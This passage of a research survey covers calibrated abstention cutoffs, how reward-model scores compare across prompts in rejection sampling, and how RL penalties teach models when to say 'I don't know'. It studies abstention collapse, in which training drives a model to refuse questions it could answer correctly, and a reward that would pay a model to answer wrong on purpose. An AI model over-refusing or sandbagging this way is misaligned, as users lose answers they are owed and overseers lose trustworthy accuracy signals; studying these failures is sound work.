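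A deployed system can also adjust its cutoff while running. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer shown. If a user rejects an answer, every more lenient cutoff would also have shown it, so the system learns about many cutoffs from a single rating. Even if an adversary picks the questions, the expected number of errors above the target grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. The excess therefore becomes negligible as a share of all questions, but there can be many errors early on. Kotte proves that ratings of shown answers alone cannot guarantee a limit at every moment if conditions can change arbitrarily. That would require checking some of the withheld answers too.

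### The standard behind the labels

A calibrated cutoff limits the rate of answers labeled wrong. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can be from the rate of answers that are actually wrong, using systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Benchmarks usually label a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one example database. This is lenient because different queries can return the same result by chance. For example, searches for customers over 60 and customers over 65 return the same list if the database has nobody aged 61 to 65.

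Liu and colleagues calibrated cutoffs on these labels, targeting a marginal risk of 10%, using 508 questions and four models. They then checked the answers against a stricter standard, which requires agreement on dozens of databases. Measured risk rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, although the answers and cutoffs had not changed.

The stricter standard was not reliable either. For two of the models, two SQL experts judged the answers without knowing either label. They judged 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the strict test to be wrong, and only 36% to 37% of those that failed it. Many answers failed because the question was ambiguous or the reference query was faulty. By the experts' judgement, the cutoffs with a 10% target had true risks of 20.0% and 17.2%. The strict test underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other, so a developer could not have corrected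 the target by adding a fixed margin.

With calibration, the labels, instead of the score, define the minimum acceptable quality, and errors the labellers cannot recognise do not count towards the target.

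## Do reward levels carry information from one prompt to another?

A calibrated cutoff can limit errors with any score, but it withholds fewer good answers if a higher score means a better answer even when the prompts differ. Training on comparisons within a prompt neither teaches a reward model to score this way nor prevents it, so only experiments can show whether real reward models' scores are comparable across prompts.

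Rejection sampling for fine-tuning is a convenient test case. A language model generates many responses, a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the language model on the responses they keep, often for several rounds. The September 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists it among the core methods of post-training. Developers have used different rules for choosing which responses to keep, and some depend on the reward level much more than others.

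### Three rules for keeping responses

Suppose a model writes three responses to each of three prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, their true quality is 3.9, 3.6 and 3.3 on prompt A, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.8 on prompt B, and 1.5, 1.1 and 0.6 on prompt C. A developer could keep the best response to each prompt, the top third of all nine responses, or every response that scores above 3. The table shows what each rule keeps, with the mean true quality in brackets.

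| Rule | Scores equal true quality | 1 added to every score | 2 added to the scores on C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | A1, B1, C1 (2.87) | A1, B1, C1 (2.87) | A1, B1, C1 (2.87) |
| Top third of the pool | A1, A2, A3 (3.60) | A1, A2, A3 (3.60) | A1, A2, C1 (3.00) |
| Every score above 3 | A1, A2, A3, B1 (3.50) | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 (3.28) | A1, A2, A3, B1, C1, C2 (2.77) |

As the first section explained, neither offset affects the best-per-prompt rule, only the per-prompt offset affects pooled selection, and both affect selection by a fixed cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 3 to 4 would undo the global offset here, but no cutoff would undo the offset on prompt C, because C1 now outscores A3 and B1.

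The best-per-prompt rule has a cost of its own. It keeps C1, a poor response, even when the scores are perfect.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process until the reward stops rising. Meta also selected the best response to each prompt when training its Llama 2 chat models that year. Dong and colleagues describe a pooled version as well, which generates one response per prompt and keeps the top 1/K of the batch. They considered it more sample-efficient but mainly used the best-per-prompt rule, because their reward model had learned from comparisons within a prompt and they thought comparing its scores across prompts was "meaningless".

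Their reward models show how arbitrary the global level can be. They trained a smaller and a larger model on the same comparisons. To bring the starting policy's average reward close to zero for PPO, they subtracted 4.82 from the smaller model's scores and 14.4 from the larger model's. To test how per-prompt offsets affect training, they changed the rewards on only about a fifth of the prompts, shifting all the rewards by the same amount, between −0.75 and 1, and adding random noise. RAFT still performed well, whereas PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward.

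In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) generated many translations of each source sentence, scaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and fine-tuned the model on every translation above a cutoff shared by all source sentences. They then raised the cutoff in steps, from as low as 0.7 to as high as 0.99, always starting above the mean reward. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 for the supervised model to 77.8 after four steps, and to 83.1 with a second round of generation. Human raters also preferred the ReST models to the supervised one, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. A shared cutoff suits translation because every prompt sets the same kind of task. But if hard sentences earn lower rewards even when the translation is good, a strict cutoff will fill the training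 set with easy sentences.

A binary reward largely avoids this problem. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) uses one to score solutions to mathematics and coding problems, so a passing score means much the same thing on every problem.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, combine a binary check with a learned score. On mathematics problems, a solution earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the lowest score that a process reward model gives to any of its steps. B-STaR keeps solutions above a cutoff $\tau$. In each of nine rounds, it resets $\tau$ and the randomness of sampling to maximise the average over 600 training problems of

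$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions kept for a problem, $n'$ is the number of those that are correct and distinct, and $n^*$ is the number of correct solutions wanted per problem. The cap of 1 prevents easy problems with dozens of correct solutions from dominating the average. The procedure chose a cutoff of 0 in the first round and −0.1 in the other eight. Resetting the cutoff alone raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 23.2% to 24.6%, and resetting both raised it to 27.8%. Because the 600 problems have known answers, this is a way of calibrating the cutoff on labelled outcomes. It corrects for a global offset in the learned score, but an offset on a single problem would remain.

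### Removing each prompt's average score

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether reward levels help with pooled selection. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt and one person's rating of each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 responses. The 30% of responses that each model scored highest had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection based on the ratings themselves.

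The researchers then removed the levels by subtracting a baseline from each prompt's scores. To get the baseline, they had two small language models write 12 more responses to the prompt, scored these with the reward model, and took the average. Subtracting it shifts the scores of the four original responses by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the small pool above, subtracting each prompt's own average has a similar effect. The top third of the pool becomes A1, B1 and C1, and its mean quality falls from 3.60 to 2.87.

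If the levels were arbitrary, removing them should not have made the selection worse. But it did for all six models:

| Reward model | Learned from | Mean rating of kept responses | Change without levels | Kept responses replaced | Mean rating, added / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 / 3.31 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 / 3.24 |
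| Tulu 3 | comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 / 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 / 3.30 |
| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 / 3.27 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 / 3.21 |

The change equals the share of responses replaced times the difference between the ratings in the last column. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. That is about three-quarters of the improvement from selecting by its original scores rather than at random. The replacements came disproportionately from prompts with poor responses. The best-rated third of prompts lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, and the worst-rated third gained between 28 and 91.

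The first three rows are the most surprising, because training on comparisons leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. The levels probably carry information because one network scores every prompt, so whatever it learns to reward on one prompt also raises scores on others. Much of what carries over seems to be how well a response fits its prompt. Across prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Dong and colleagues were right that comparisons do not guarantee meaningful levels, but "meaningless" is too strong a description of the levels in these models.

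Removing the levels also hurt selection in other tests. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On news articles, the selected summaries covered a smaller share of the key content for five of the six models, although the drop was clear for only four. On HelpSteer, the responses selected by two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 0.10 and 0.22 points lower.

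Subtracting the average removes real differences in quality along with any arbitrary offsets, so these losses do not rule out such offsets. A better correction would remove only the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting a fraction of the average. They chose the fraction, in steps of a tenth, using half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. In 11 of 12 cases, the best fraction was zero. More elaborate corrections also showed no clear improvement over the original scores.

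Better reward levels could still improve pooled selection considerably. If each model kept its rankings within prompts but distributed the places ideally across prompts, the mean rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06. The first gain is somewhat inflated because the same noisy ratings are used to choose the ideal distribution and to grade it. Even so, most of what a reward model could still gain in pooled selection comes from differences between prompts, which did not help best-of-n in Landesberg's study.

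### Training on the averages

To find out whether training can improve the levels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models to predict HelpSteer ratings. For one prompt with scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left[(r_j - \bar r) - (h_j - \bar h)\right]^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, so a per-prompt offset does not affect it. The second part compares the average score with the average rating, so it determines the offset. If the ratings are 4, 3, 3 and 2 and every score is one point too low, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

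The researchers trained one version with both parts, one with the averages shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30% of the responses. Pair accuracy is the share of comparisons within a prompt that a model gets right.

| Averages in training | 1.7B: mean rating | 1.7B: pair accuracy | 0.6B: mean rating | 0.6B: pair accuracy |
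|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Training on the correct averages improved the selected set by 0.10 to 0.12 points, and did so with every seed. But the models trained without averages were the best at ranking responses within a prompt. The usual benchmarks measure pair accuracy, so a developer who relied on them would have picked a reward model that selected a worse set.

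The trade-off did not recur in a second experiment, with models trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. The 1.7B model trained on correct averages beat the version without averages on both measures, with a pair accuracy of 68.1% against 65.0%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model came close on pair accuracy, at 66.8%, but the responses it selected from HelpSteer had a mean rating 0.18 points lower. Correct levels therefore helped in both experiments and made ranking within prompts slightly worse in only one.

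Choosing among existing reward models by the quality of their selections made less difference, gaining 0.04 points over choosing by pair accuracy. The gain came entirely from prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. These prompts don't affect pair accuracy because there is nothing to rank, but a pooled selection should keep all four responses if they are good and none if they are bad.

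### Moving a cutoff to another dataset

Pooled selection always keeps the share of responses that the developer chose, while the share kept by a fixed score cutoff depends on the data. For each model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, these cutoffs kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models and about 32% for the sixth, the Llama-based Skywork model.

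A higher share may only mean that HelpSteer2 has more good responses, since a cutoff with a stable meaning would then let more of them through. The mean rating of the kept responses did stay in a similar range, 3.2 to 3.4. The results for poor responses are more worrying. The researchers also fitted cutoffs to limit the share of kept responses rated below 2. On HelpSteer2, this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four models, but the original values were only 0.4% to 3.1%. For one DPA cutoff, the share rose from 0.4% on HelpSteer to 8.0% on HelpSteer2.

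A training set can tolerate a few more poor examples, but a developer who had promised a limit of 5% would have exceeded it. The two datasets had different raters, instructions and responses, so the comparison cannot show whether the reward or the human standard changed.

### Do people use the same standard on every prompt?

How useful a reward level is also depends on what the human ratings mean. If a prompt asks for next week's winning lottery numbers, the best possible reply explains that nobody can know them. A rater who compares replies with the best one the prompt allows might give this reply a 4, while a rater who applies the same standard of usefulness to every prompt might give it a 1. Pooled selection based on the second rater's scores would leave such replies out of the training set.

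One clue is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. This share is high when some prompts consistently get better-rated responses than others, and zero when one response's rating doesn't help predict the rating of another response to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Human helpfulness ratings | Reward models and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
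| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 scorers) |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six main models) |

HelpSteer's raters judged each response independently. HelpSteer2's raters judged a prompt's two responses one after the other, which may have encouraged them to rate the responses against each other. In the HelpSteer2 training data, the two ratings are slightly negatively correlated (−0.08), as one would expect if a good response made the other look worse. But ratings of language complexity have a high between-prompt share in both datasets (0.64 and 0.68), so raters can apply a shared scale to at least some qualities. The datasets also differ in where the responses came from and who rated them, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these causes.

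The ratings also contain noise, which lowers the human share. Correcting for it raises the share on HelpSteer to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rater is, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. On HelpSteer2 the share stays near zero after correction.

On HelpSteer, part of the models' variation between prompts does predict human judgement. When the researchers split each prompt's responses into two halves, the average human ratings of the halves correlated at only 0.38. The models' average scores on one half correlated with the human ratings of the other at 0.22 to 0.31, not far below. On HelpSteer2, both kinds of correlation were close to zero.

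Another part of the reward level looks like an arbitrary offset. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 released reward models tested scored responses to longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated them about as helpful as responses to shorter prompts. A rule that pools these scores across prompts would tend to favour short prompts for no good reason.

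The selection experiments provide the evidence that the useful part of a model's between-prompt share outweighs the rest. IFEval is especially helpful because a program applies its checks regardless of what people expect of a prompt. The size of the share does not show which part dominates, because applying the same increasing function to all the scores can change the share without changing which responses a pooled rule keeps.

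### Learning levels from users' reactions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model to give comparable scores across prompts, so that one cutoff could filter out unacceptable responses to any prompt. Their labels came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model read the user's message after each response and rated the reaction on a five-level scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In an initial sample, about 82% of the messages expressed no clear reaction, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive, so the researchers also counted engaged follow-up questions as positive. After they discarded the neutral cases, 186,000 responses remained, labelled from 1 to 4.

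The reward model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the levels 1, 2 and 3, and adds these probabilities up:

$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6, which is the expected label. Each label belongs to a single response, so adding a constant to every score on a prompt would worsen the fit.

Peng and colleagues tested their model on 948 new WildChat cases, measuring how often it scored a response that pleased its user above one that did not, usually to a different prompt. It did clearly better than several reward models trained on comparisons. However, it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and nearly the same labelling process as its training data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the 8-billion-parameter version on HelpSteer, the responses it selected had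 a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Removing the levels lowered this mean by 0.17 points, also within the other models' range. Training for comparability therefore produced levels that were useful for this task, but no better than those of ordinary reward models.

Users also judge responses by their own standards, and they often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that were wrong for this reason, about 0.3% of the total. Without this correction, the share of harmful requests on which their 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

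### Does better selection produce a better model?

No experiment has yet shown that using informative reward levels to select higher-rated responses improves the model trained on them. In a first attempt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data once with the original scores and once with the levels removed, which produced two quite different sets. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, using a method that learns directly from preferences. LLM judges found no difference between the two models.

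This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the test was unlikely to detect one. Both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained starting model, so training had almost no effect for better data to improve. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge gave the same verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

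A higher mean rating might also fail to help because pooled selection takes more responses from prompts that the model already handles well, and the model may have more to learn from other prompts. Zeng and colleagues' cap addresses a version of this concern.

A decisive experiment would fine-tune the same model on equally large sets chosen in five ways: at random, by the best score on each prompt, by the top scores in the pool, by the top scores after removing each prompt's level, and by the top human ratings in the pool. The sets would need to be large enough for training to clearly improve the starting model, with several seeds per run. Blind human ratings and programmatic checks would measure the results on new prompts, reported separately for easy and hard ones. If training on the top human ratings did not beat training on the best score for each prompt, more informative levels would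 not be worth pursuing for this purpose. If it did, comparing the sets chosen by top scores with and without levels would show how much of the benefit current reward levels provide.

The question about human standards needs a separate test on the same responses. One group of raters would see each response alone, and another would see all the responses to a prompt together. Both groups would rate each response from 0 to 4 and say whether they would prefer it to no response. If the between-prompt share of the ratings fell sharply in the second group while the yes-or-no answers stayed the same, the rating procedure would explain much of the difference between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, and the yes-or-no answers would be the better labels for setting a shared cutoff.

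## Can a model learn when to refuse from relative rewards?

Most of the cutoffs so far are for software that decides whether to show an answer the model has already written. A model can also make this decision itself by replying "I don't know". Training then compares the reward for this reply with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt, which could include clarifying questions as well as answers. Adding the same constant to all these rewards doesn't change the comparison. A model might therefore learn when to refuse from relative rewards alone, without a meaningful zero in the score or a calibrated cutoff.

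### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$ and abstaining earns $\rho$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected reward of

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda.$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than $\rho$, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda + \rho}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. It is 0.75 when the penalty is 3 and the reward for abstaining is 0. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

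| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 7 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model is rewarded differently for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining, its break-even confidence is the gap between the rewards for abstaining and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change this threshold, but raising only the reward for abstaining increases it, which makes the model more cautious. A good refusal policy therefore depends on where the reward for abstaining falls between the other two.

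Chow derived this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots. The paper argues that models keep guessing because most benchmarks use the rewards in the last row of the table, which never favour abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the prompt and penalising wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$, which makes the break-even confidence equal to $t$.

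For a target of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) corrects the figure to 3. The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. The two scales are equivalent, because multiplying the first set of rewards by $1-t$ and then adding $t$ gives the second.

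### What comparisons say about the gaps

Best-of-n only requires a reward model to rank a refusal correctly against the candidate answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The model has to choose between answering and abstaining before anyone knows whether its answer is right, and training averages the scores of its right and wrong answers.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses depends on how consistently raters prefer one to the other. Suppose they prefer a right answer to a wrong one 98% of the time, and a refusal to a wrong answer 95% of the time. The gaps are then 3.89 and 2.94, the natural logarithms of 0.98/0.02 and 0.95/0.05. The break-even confidence, above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing, is 2.94/3.89, or 0.76. If raters can't spot the errors and choose a confident wrong answer as often as a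 refusal, the second gap is zero, and answering has the higher expected reward at any confidence above zero.

These percentages do not measure how much harm an error does. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of medicine might both lose 98% of comparisons with the right answer and 95% with a refusal, which would give both prompts a break-even of 0.76. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimates of the gaps more precise, but it would not make the model more careful about medicine. To make it more careful, a developer has to set the penalty directly or collect judgements that take the stakes into account.

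The same arithmetic applies to refusing harmful requests, but with a different penalty. Suppose a harmless answer earns 1, a harmful one earns $-H$ and refusing earns 0. If answering would cause harm with probability $h$, its expected reward is $(1-h) - hH$, so the model should refuse when $h$ is above $1/(1+H)$. With a penalty of 99, it should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%.

A model's confidence in its facts does not help it decide when to refuse dangerous requests, since accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are more dangerous than inaccurate ones. The harm from complying also varies enormously between requests, so a single penalty won't work as it can in a trivia game. If a reward combines helpfulness with a penalty for harm, as in *Safe RLHF*, refusals also get a score for each. The difference in reward between complying and refusing has to be right for each kind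 of request.

### How refusing can spread

Even with the right rewards, training may not reach the right policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty for wrong answers can lead a model to refuse questions it could answer correctly.

They write the probability of answering as $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number the model computes from the prompt. Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is right, and let abstaining earn zero. The expected gain from answering is $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$, and the average update pushes $v$ by

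$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,m.$$

The direction is correct for each question considered alone. If each question had its own $v$, training with a weak drift penalty would end close to Chow's rule. But a language model computes $v$ with parameters that all questions share, so an update on one question changes the answer rate on others.

One of their simulations used equal numbers of questions with a 90% and a 20% chance of a right answer. With a penalty of 4.5, answering breaks even at an 82% chance of being right. Answering gains 0.45 points on the first kind of question and loses 3.4 on the second, so the best policy is to answer only the first kind. But the average push on a parameter that raises or lowers the answer rate for all questions is −1.475, so the model begins to refuse both kinds. With a penalty of 1, answering gains 0.8 on the first kind and loses 0.6 on the second.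 The average push is then slightly positive, and the model doesn't collapse into refusing both kinds.

The model could still learn to tell the two kinds apart, but its updates become smaller as it stops answering. The factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 at 0.01%. A model that almost never answers also produces very few examples of which answers earn a reward.

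Developers might expect the penalty for drifting from the reference policy to prevent this. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, taken over responses that the new policy samples. Its pull on $v$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,(v_0 - v),$$

where $v_0$ is the reference model's value. The same shrinking factor appears, so the restoring force fades along with the reward gradient. The total penalty is small too. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, a policy that refuses everything has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or 2.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, this costs 0.02 points of reward, while answering 88% of both kinds of question in the example loses 1.3. The reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, would grow without limit as the new policy stopped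 answering.

Che and colleagues' analysis gives three conditions for collapse:

- Answering every question loses score on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range.
- The model samples abstention as an action during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The average training reward is a poor warning sign because it rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

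They tested the mechanism by training all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The first token of each response either began an answer or refused. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that differed only in having no reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions suppressed the answers to easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was almost zero.

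A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. It stayed near a 0.01% answer rate for about 6,000 updates and then recovered, with a median of 1.0 but a mean of only 0.65. Larger models may therefore recover eventually, but few developers would keep training for thousands of updates while the model refused almost everything.

The researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition and gave the model a fixed point at which to refuse, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also did not test refusals in free-form text. The first condition is still plausible for difficult questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each error, Che and colleagues count at least 33 of more than 36 leading models that scored below zero in 2025.

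### How group normalization erases the penalty

The collapse in the full model did not depend on dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because Che and colleagues used a method without that step. Such normalization causes a separate problem. It can make a penalty of −1 equivalent to 0, as the first section showed with one success and three failures. It can also change the break-even confidence when abstention is an option.

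Suppose a model rarely answers a question, so that a group of $G$ responses contains one answer with reward $r$ and $G-1$ abstentions with reward zero. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The answer's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1},$$

with the sign of $r$. In a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty was 1, 4.5 or 9. The average push towards answering is proportional to $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, which is positive whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

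A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the break-even at 0.82 thus gets a break-even of 0.50. The model learns to answer questions on which it has a 60% or 70% chance of being right, although such answers lose points on average under the chosen penalty. When answers are common enough for several to appear in each group, the penalty takes effect again and discourages the model from answering these questions. The answer rate for questions between the two break-even points settles at around $1/G$, so the group size $G$ determines how often the model abstains. Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty drops out, both by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter decision rule on a real model's signals. They did not train a full model with normalization.

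He, He and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They wanted one model to follow whatever confidence target $t$ a user states in the prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers. In a failed earlier attempt by other researchers, the model made about as many errors whatever the target. He, He and colleagues observed that most groups in such training contain only one or two distinct rewards, so normalization removes the size of the penalty from the update.

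Take a group with six abstentions and two wrong answers:

| Target | Penalty | Normalized advantages, abstain / wrong | Mean subtracted only, abstain / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +2.25 / −6.75 |

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which restored the difference between targets but let prompts with high targets dominate the updates. To limit this, they multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. This factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not change the break-even point. They raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 to get a strong signal early in training and stability later.

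With this method, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates for different targets were almost identical. Relative rewards can therefore teach a model to adjust how often it abstains, as long as the algorithm preserves the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

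The model still missed the 0.9 target by nine points. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, its accuracy on those it chose to answer averaged 38 points below the target across ten targets. Stating a target can steer the model but does not guarantee an error rate.

### Rewards that vary with difficulty

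Another proposal, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. It builds on TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For each question, TIAR samples eight responses and calculates $\hat p$, the share of attempted answers that are right. It sets the ideal reward for abstaining at $1 - 2\hat p$, which is 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

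This strengthens the training signal but does not change which questions the model should refuse. Answering has an expected reward of $2p - 1$ and abstaining has one of $1 - 2p$, so abstaining is still better when $p < 0.5$. At $p = 0.25$, the advantage of abstaining over answering doubles from 0.5 to 1. A developer who needs a stricter standard than 50% also has to change the penalty.

Putting the new value directly into the rewards raised the group mean on hard questions, which lowered the advantage of the rare right answers. Average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. Pan and colleagues therefore compute the advantages from the original rewards and add $1 - 2\hat p$ only to the advantages of abstentions. If all eight responses are abstentions, there are no attempts from which to calculate $\hat p$ and the method makes no correction, so it cannot help a model that has already stopped answering.

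The reported gains are small. Che and colleagues measured abstention with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce with one training run per method. Neither method collapsed into refusing. Che and colleagues point out that both methods use a penalty of 1, so normalization has no other penalty to erase, and that answering may not have been worse than refusing on average for their training questions.

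Pan and colleagues also trained a model directly on preference pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions beyond the model's knowledge. On one dataset, their Llama model reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for TruthRL. They attribute the drop to excessive abstention, but their own figures do not support this. The dataset appears to have only 23 answerable questions, and the reported precision implies that the preference-trained model wrongly refused three of them and TruthRL two. Most of the accuracy gap must therefore come from wrong answers.

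### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The developer applies the threshold only at deployment, showing the answer if $c$ is above the break-even. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2.$$

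The last two terms are a Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q - c)$, so the best report is $c = q$. The incentive to report $q$ does not weaken when the model becomes cautious, because the model always produces an answer and a report.

Without the first term, the model could score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.79. If it gave a deliberately wrong answer and reported 0, it would score 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the expected reward for the honest attempt rises to 1.39, while the deliberate error still gets 1. Che and colleagues show that for any $\alpha$ above 1, greater accuracy always increases the expected reward.

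The reward is still relative, but the labels tie the reported confidence to observed outcomes, so the confidence that the developer compares with the threshold has an absolute meaning.

In three runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share answered reached 98% and accuracy 94%. The confidence came from a small predictor that took the model's internal state as input, so these results do not show that the model could reliably state its confidence in words.

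An existing method called RLCR does train models to state their confidence, with equal weights on correctness and the Brier score. He and colleagues prove that its reward is closely related to their own. If a model answers whenever the target is below its confidence $c$, and each answer earns $Y - t$, then twice its total reward over all targets is

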